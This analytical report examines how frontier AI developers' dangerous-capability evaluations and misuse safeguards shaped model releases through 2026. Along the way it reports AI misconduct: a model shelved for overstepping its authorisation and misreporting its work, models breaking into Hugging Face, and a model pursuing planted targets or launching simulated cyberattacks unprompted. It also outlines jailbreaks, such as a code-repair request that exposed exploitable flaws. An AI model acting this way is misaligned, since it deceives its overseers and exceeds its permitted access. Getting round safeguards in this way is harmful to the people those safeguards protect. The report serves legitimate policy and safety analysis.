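| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where the P value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6 times in 100. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 80 per cent against 62.5, which was significant. Leaving out the dropouts can bias a randomised comparison, though here almost equal numbers left each group. Testing several tasks also makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant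 difference by chance.

The AI group did make faster progress. They succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final one of the DNA task, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

Participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach manual skills better than reading text.

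### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help.

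The result is more informative about the difference in percentage points than about the ratio of success rates. A standard calculation on the same counts gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial is strong evidence against a gain that large, but it does not exclude the forecast's implied ratio of 2.25 between the success rates with and without AI. The forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed even without AI.

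The low completion rates reduced the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

A null result from such a trial should change people's minds only moderately. If someone initially considered no effect and a doubling of the odds equally likely, learning only that the result was not significant at the 5 per cent level should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. If they were instead comparing no effect with a tripling, their probability of a tripling should fall from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent.

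Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance, though other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

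The trial therefore makes a very large gain unlikely for untrained people using mid-2025 models, but a 1.4-fold or even twofold gain remains possible. The trial could also overestimate or underestimate the gain for real attackers. Participants had a working laboratory, but they could not ask anyone for help and had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

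### What developers did after the null result

Developers probably knew about the trial. It tested models from three of them, and their association, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. A company that uncritically accepted the finding of "no significant difference" could have cited it as a reason to loosen its biological safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the month the trial came out, but gave competitors' behaviour as the reason. Its July 2026 policy still required misuse classifiers. OpenAI was still classifying models under its April 2025 thresholds in September 2026, so the trial had not led it to redefine dangerous help.

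This evidence covers only the written rules of two companies. A developer can adjust a classifier to block fewer legitimate questions, or give a question set more or less weight, without announcing either change. The trial could have influenced such decisions without outsiders being able to tell.

Developers also had good reasons not to relax their safeguards. By February 2026 the tested models were at least six months old, and the best estimate was a modest gain rather than none. The trial had tested the models with their classifiers off, so it gave no evidence about whether the classifiers worked.

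### The same models with written answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), published the same month, found a large gain from many of the same models. The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI.

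The study's main figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio and slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly three and a half.

On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 for novices without it and 22.2 for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3 per cent and experts 31. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. In molecular biology the experts scored higher, with 32.5 per cent compared with 25.3 for novices with AI.

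Models working alone scored 49.2 per cent on the same molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices using them. People often failed to get the best answer out of a model, or to accept it when they did. METR says more generally that trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together.

This study and Active Site's trial probably came out so differently because they set different tasks. When a model answers a written question, the novice only has to copy the answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. Newer AI cannot explain the difference, since participants in both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

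One exception in the study suggests that the models were helping people find relevant papers. On a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53.4 per cent and people without it scored 58.2 per cent, which is no real difference. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the need to search for it. Refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected that task, so this explanation is tentative.

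Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it may include people who had trouble but didn't mention it. It is still worrying for the safeguards of early and mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers in particular, because only 11 per cent of participants used Opus 4. The researchers urge developers to show that a model does not make dangerous biology easier, or to add much stronger safeguards before making it widely available. The models in the study had already been on the market for months when they made this recommendation.

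### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that preceded Active Site's trial and also took place in a real laboratory. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work worked on a three-day task that ended with bacteria producing a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone.

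On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26 per cent of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The other group's total is unclear, because the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped people in both groups when they got stuck.

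Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but too few to establish it. They argue that researchers should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people instead of pursuing statistical significance. In an early version of the study, for example, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any gain is easy to see. But as the Active Site trial shows, a trial loses statistical power if hardly anyone finishes with AI either. Measuring each stage of the task separately reduces this problem, and both teams favour doing so.

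OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, eight months before the Los Alamos paper came out. The pilot was useful for designing later trials but came too late to inform any decision about releasing o1.

### Experts and models from 2026

Trials with novices provide evidence about whether a model helps people with little training make known weapons. The higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams and new kinds of weapon, so developers need to test experts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes such a trial in virology, which Anthropic lists under ASL-4. Participants with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone.

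In 2026, Anthropic ran further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned an average of 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos-class models was to partners in cyber defence, so the restriction does not appear to be a response to the biological result.

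People who study these risks disagree about whether testing experts or testing novices gives earlier warning. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time a novice can build something dangerous with AI, people with partial training may have been getting serious help for years. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

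The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, the United States would have about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. This calculation leaves out how much more likely an expert is to succeed. It also leaves out people with an ordinary biology degree, who are numerous and partly trained.

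*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts or any model released in 2026.

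## Releases that went ahead with added safeguards

The laboratory trials came too late to affect the launches of the models they tested, but developers' own pre-launch tests are quicker. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly concluded from these tests that a new model might be dangerous, and then released it with extra safeguards. This pattern suggests that evaluations change how a company releases a model more often than whether it does. A list of launches can't prove that one is more common than the other, because it leaves out the models that companies held back. But the companies' documents describe which results they relied on, which safeguards they added and who lost access.

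### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a research tool with software that could operate a web browser and run code, two months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. OpenAI made a similar choice, treating the agent as its first system with High capability in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

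Most of the agent's scores were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. The agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on the faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. The clearest gain was in a test by SecureBio, which picked ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven biosecurity specialists tried a version without refusals. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, though it still made mistakes that could delay them by months.

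OpenAI explained that each recent gain looked minor, but that several together could carry a model over the threshold. This is sensible, since a company that compares each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without noticing. But OpenAI named no score that would have kept the agent below High. It had also been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and may have found the High label easier to accept in July than in April because it could now meet the label's requirements.

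To meet those requirements, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or an attack. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biological content and passed any it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also scanned conversations for suspicious users and banned those it caught. Scientists working on vaccines or therapies therefore lost detailed help with designing, modifying or growing anything that replicates itself. OpenAI was still building a programme to restore some of that help to vetted customers.

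Tests of the safeguards had a more visible effect than tests of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Red-teamers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

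OpenAI also ran an uplift trial with the safeguards on, so it tested the safeguards rather than the model's underlying capabilities. People without a background in biology took one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin, they averaged 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, which it considered large, and got P values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values this close to 1 are evidence that the true gain was below 0.6, and not merely a sign that the trial was too small. A smaller gain on abrin remains possible.

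### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI had a more definite rule for cybersecurity. To count as High, a model had to reach a set level on each of three tests. The first was a set of professional capture-the-flag exercises. The second, CVE-Bench, measured how consistently the model could find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, required the model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Failing any of these tests was evidence that a model was not High, but passing all three did not prove that it was.

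GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, passed all three cybersecurity tests, while every earlier model had failed at least one. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could no longer rule out High capability. It had described the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI therefore indicated what would have led to a different choice, although it did not give the pass marks in its explanation.

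The margin between the two models may have been thin. They tied on the capture-the-flag exercises, and the new model did clearly better on Cyber Range, solving 12 of 15 scenarios to the old one's 8. But OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, and on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102. If this test kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, luck could explain why the two models were classified differently.

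In outside testing, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the new model did only about as well as the old one at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 per cent against 75) and at evading detection (53 against 52), and it solved none of the problems in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software. The results fit OpenAI's cautious wording better than the post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

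The safeguards had little effect on most customers. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming at once, while OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate its use at scale. OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. People who often did sensitive security work, such as testing a client's defences, had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep the advanced functions.

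These safeguards did worse in testing than those for ChatGPT agent. In 1,375 hours, red-teamers working with earlier Codex models found six universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system and 14 partial ones. Another group confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. UK AISI took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that, with up to 200 tries per request, worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI judged that its red-teamers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch, because an attacker would still face the other layers of protection. It promised to fix the jailbreaks after launch. It did not say what results would have led it to delay.

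### CB-1, CB-2 and one Claude model in two forms

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, and CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of scarce specialists.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with new safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

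According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to describe helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but version 3.3 of the policy changed this to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems close to the older threshold but can fall far short of the newer one, because helping a team is much easier than replacing its best scientist.

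Anthropic strengthened the biological safeguards anyway. Its classifiers had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It cited its concern about well-resourced attackers and the models' growing ability to do real scientific work. One example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without having trained for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

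Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with requests related to cybersecurity, suspected attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI. Partners in cyber defence could use Mythos 5 without the cyber restrictions, and Anthropic planned to let a small number of biologists use it without the biological ones. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both models three days after the launch because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

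The cyber results offer the best comparison in this group. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Two months later, it released to the public a model that, with safeguards off, was modestly better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview. The capability tests therefore cannot explain the wider release. The evidence about safeguards, however, had changed. Outside testers working for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

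Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such a model generally once its safeguards were strong enough. It set this condition in advance and kept to it, but named no test result that would satisfy it. The company also accepts that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. A thousand hours without a jailbreak is good evidence that the safeguards will stop casual attackers, but weaker evidence that they will stop a criminal group that can keep trying for months.

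### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

A monitor can fail by missing dangerous requests or by blocking harmless ones. Recall is the share of dangerous items it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI published both for most parts of its two systems:

| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, first stage | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
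| ChatGPT agent, second stage | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, first stage | Any cybersecurity | Over 90% | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, second stage, users' requests | Dangerous cyber content | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, second stage, model's answers | Dangerous cyber content | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About a third of the flags on dangerous biology were wrong, as were about three quarters of the flags on GPT-5.3-Codex's answers. OpenAI tested the second stages on examples chosen to be hard, including earlier jailbreaks and borderline cases, so these error rates don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous requests, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

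Precision in real use also depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 110 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. False alarms also burden the company's own reviewers, who may take longer to find a real attacker as a result. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex.

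For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but they mostly affect a small group of users. If biologists, chemists and security workers accounted for 4 per cent of sessions and the safeguards triggered in all of them, the average could still be under 5 per cent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biological questions that go to the older model "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic admits that the safeguards are stricter than ideal and says it made them broad so that it could release the model sooner.

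Falling back to another model inconveniences users less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 still answers. A programmer may hardly notice the difference, but a gene-therapy researcher loses the improvement that Anthropic advertised. Business customers also have to let Anthropic keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic also planned to drop Fable 5 from its standard subscriptions after two weeks, but because it might not have enough computing capacity, not because of an evaluation.

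OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber monitors may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts them, and it offers verified users more freedom. Verified users have less of their work blocked but must complete paperwork, which is easier for an established security firm than for a student or an unpaid volunteer who maintains free software.

### When every new model gets the safeguards

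*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. The same choice soon became routine. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex the same way, "like other recent models". Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5's successor, that model again came in two forms.

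Once a company applies its safeguards to every new model, only a score high enough to suggest that a model has reached the next threshold could change its decision. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, found results close to those of GPT-5.2-Codex, and kept the same safeguards. All four tests measured whether the model could fix faulty experiments or knew things specialists rarely write down, which helps show whether a model is at OpenAI's High level. None measured whether it could help design a new biological threat, as one test of ChatGPT agent had, so they were poorly suited to detecting the next level, Critical.

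Defenders of the tests can reply that safeguards vary in strength. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause an expected harm of *D*, in arbitrary units. A narrow classifier prevents 80 per cent of the harm but blocks work worth 1 unit, while a broad one prevents 95 per cent but blocks work worth 5. The narrow classifier is worth using once *D* exceeds 1.25, and the broad one is better once *D* exceeds about 27. A test that raises the company's estimate of *D* from 10 to 40 therefore changes which classifier it should use, although it should use one in either case.

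Anthropic expanded its biological safeguards for Fable 5 even though the model did not cross CB-2. The classifiers it was already running on its frontier models blocked a narrow set of weapons questions. With Fable 5, it began diverting most biology and chemistry questions, and cited what the models could now do as a reason. This supports the reply to the sceptical view, under which the results should have changed nothing. No published rule required the expansion, however, so another company with the same results could have left its classifiers unchanged.

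Test results also still matter for smaller and cheaper models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons, but it treated the later Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. The companies had come to take precautions automatically with their most capable models, but their less capable ones were still reaching the threshold one at a time, so testing one of these can decide whether its users face the restrictions.

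The case that evaluations led to added safeguards is weaker for OpenAI's cyber protections. OpenAI began safety training specific to cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, before it had rated any of its models High in cybersecurity capability, and widened the protections with each release. Its test results probably influenced that schedule, but the expectation that the next model would be better at hacking probably did too. When red-teamers defeated the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to launch the model and left the repairs for later.

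In all these cases, the results pushed the companies toward more safeguards. No low score led either company to remove a safeguard from a model that already had it. Anthropic intends to narrow Fable 5's restrictions, but it expects to do this by making the classifiers more accurate, not by finding that the model is less dangerous than it feared.

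## Models delayed, restricted or withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes gone beyond adding safeguards and kept a model or its strongest functions from the public. Such a decision does not by itself show that dangerous-capability evaluations matter, because a company can hold a model back for other reasons. The model may overstep its users' instructions, its misuse classifiers may be too weak, an earlier model may have caused an incident, or a government may have intervened. The table lists eight cases in chronological order.

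| Model | Date | Finding | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Wrote convincing text | Small version released first, full model in November | Fear of malicious use |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | None announced at the time | Delayed, then released in August | More safety tests before an irreversible step |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very good at finding software vulnerabilities | Selected users only | Unsafe for general release |
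| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | Suspended three days after launch, later restored | US government directive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | High in cybersecurity | Released in stages | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | August and September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Some internal work paused, release partly delayed, strongest functions restricted | Safeguards needed strengthening |
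| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Overstepped its authorisation and misreported its work | Shelved | Missed OpenAI's safety and alignment bar |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Disclosed November 2026 | Misuse classifiers fell short | General release paused | Classifiers must improve first |

### GPT-2 and OpenAI's open-weight model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI had no safety framework or capability threshold at the time, but its staff had read GPT-2's output and found some of it convincing.

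OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, a team at Cornell found that readers thought the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the August version, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI published the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It seems to have given more weight to the lack of reported harm than to the evidence that harm was possible.

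The best explanation for the delay is an informal judgement about what the model could do. Critics called the original announcement a publicity stunt, and it did attract a great deal of attention, but publicity does not explain why OpenAI spent nine months releasing larger versions and working with outside researchers. By August two computer scientists had published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI was gaining little by withholding the original.

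OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 underwent much more formal testing. Altman had planned to release it in early summer, but in June he postponed it because of what he called an unexpected research advance. On 11 July he postponed it again to run more safety tests, pointing out that nobody can take back published weights.

OpenAI's researchers tested what an attacker could do after downloading the model. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on problems involved in creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises. Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. In biology, it could do little more than open-weight models that other companies had already published. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

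OpenAI announced no bad result in July, so the delay was meant to gather information before an irreversible choice. That information could have changed the choice, because if the retrained model had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that anyone with the weights could have removed. However, the test's value depended on its benchmark, and OpenAI never said what score would have put o3 at High.

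Competition is a plausible second motive for the July delay. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a strong model, and some commentators suspected that OpenAI wanted time to improve its own. OpenAI could have had both motives, but the retraining experiments are good evidence that it used at least part of the delay as it had promised.

### Claude Mythos Preview

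Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company considered the model too good at finding cyber vulnerabilities to be safe for general release. Anthropic gave access to cyber defenders and to companies that run critical software, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

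A capability result most likely led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. But the main thresholds in the company's policy concern chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, so it seems to have acted largely on its own judgement rather than because a rule required it. The decision is evidence that evaluations affect releases, but not that rules set in advance govern them.

Limited computing capacity could also explain the restriction. Anthropic was worried about running short of capacity in June and might have welcomed a reason to serve fewer people. But it could have saved capacity by raising the price or limiting each customer's use, without choosing customers by whether they defended computer systems.

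Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because describing a model as too good at hacking to release is good advertising for it. The restriction also gave large companies early access to a model their competitors could not buy. These benefits may have made it easier for Anthropic to decide to restrict the model.

In June, Anthropic released a model of similar ability to the public after its new safeguards had held up in testing, while it was still worried about capacity. This counts against both explanations. If capacity had been the main reason for the restriction, Anthropic would have been more likely to wait until it had more. The release fits the reason the company gave in April, that its safeguards were not yet strong enough.

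### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June but suspended it after three days, together with Mythos 5, because of a US government export-control directive. The company's own evaluations had led it to release Fable 5 with safeguards, and it did not reverse that judgement.

The Trump administration said it had acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to it. To demonstrate the jailbreak, someone reportedly gave Fable 5 a piece of software and asked it to fix the code. Fable 5 would have refused a direct request to break into a server, but it found the software's security flaws in order to repair them. An attacker could then have exploited the same flaws in any unrepaired copy. The administration required Anthropic to fix this weakness as a condition for restoring access.

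Critics of the order replied that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the same flaws. If so, the demonstration showed no uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from models already on the market. It did show that a harmless-sounding request could get around the safeguards, and the same request might have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Establishing how dangerous the jailbreak was would have required comparing the models on harder software.

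The critics also doubted that Anthropic could meet the condition. A programmer asking for secure code and an attacker looking for a way in both need the model to notice the same mistakes. Anthropic could block both requests, but that would make the model less useful for programming.

The detailed accounts of the demonstration come mainly from opponents of the order, so they may omit evidence that supports it. Even on the administration's account, a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn too, because Anthropic had already deliberately lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5's users.

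Outside pressure therefore caused the suspension, and the evidence the government cited was about safeguards. The demonstration showed a trick that worked for one kind of request, so it did not contradict Anthropic's report that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak. The company and the government applied different standards, and the government's prevailed for a time. Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate and later restored access. Scripps News reported that the company had released updates to both Fable and Mythos by November.

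### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages in mid-2026. It had assessed the model as High in cybersecurity, but it had treated models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so the rating alone cannot explain the staged release.

New safeguards may partly explain the staged release. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks. Staging a release lets a company see how new classifiers work with a few customers before millions of people depend on them. Government pressure is another possible reason, given what had just happened to Fable 5. OpenAI does not link the staged release to a particular test result in its later posts on Astra, so the case is weak evidence for any of these causes.

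### GPT-6 Astra

The record is much clearer for Astra, Sol's successor, and few other cases have so short a gap between result and action. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next morning, the company announced the conclusion and the pause on internal work that did not meet its new security requirements.

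The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

OpenAI then gathered the evidence for its finding of 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

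Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. It built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have argued that "many" had not been shown and stayed at High, but it applied the stricter label, which carries heavier obligations. This is strong evidence that developers do not always read ambiguous results in their own favour.

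OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It never gave the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the finding delayed the public release. The rollout began on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and API users. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI at first admitted only a small group of testers, and planned to extend access later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

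Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring.

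A break-in caused some of the other delays that summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the pauses were meant to secure its training systems. The break-in accounts for most of the interruption to training, but OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's strongest functions because of the capability finding.

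Comparing Sol and Astra comes close to the test supporters of if-then commitments would want. OpenAI assessed two successive models under the same framework, rated one High and the other Critical, and imposed stricter controls on the Critical one. But the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two releases and might have led OpenAI to tighten its controls on any new model. The pause on internal Astra work is better evidence of the evaluation's effect than the general tightening, because OpenAI announced the pause together with the capability result and applied it to Astra.

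Astra also had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model does what its users and developers intend. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 48 per cent in what appears to be the same evaluation, but does not explain the difference.

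An independent study published by the UK AI Security Institute on 28 September found that Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Astra had been on the market for more than three weeks by then, and OpenAI did not withdraw it.

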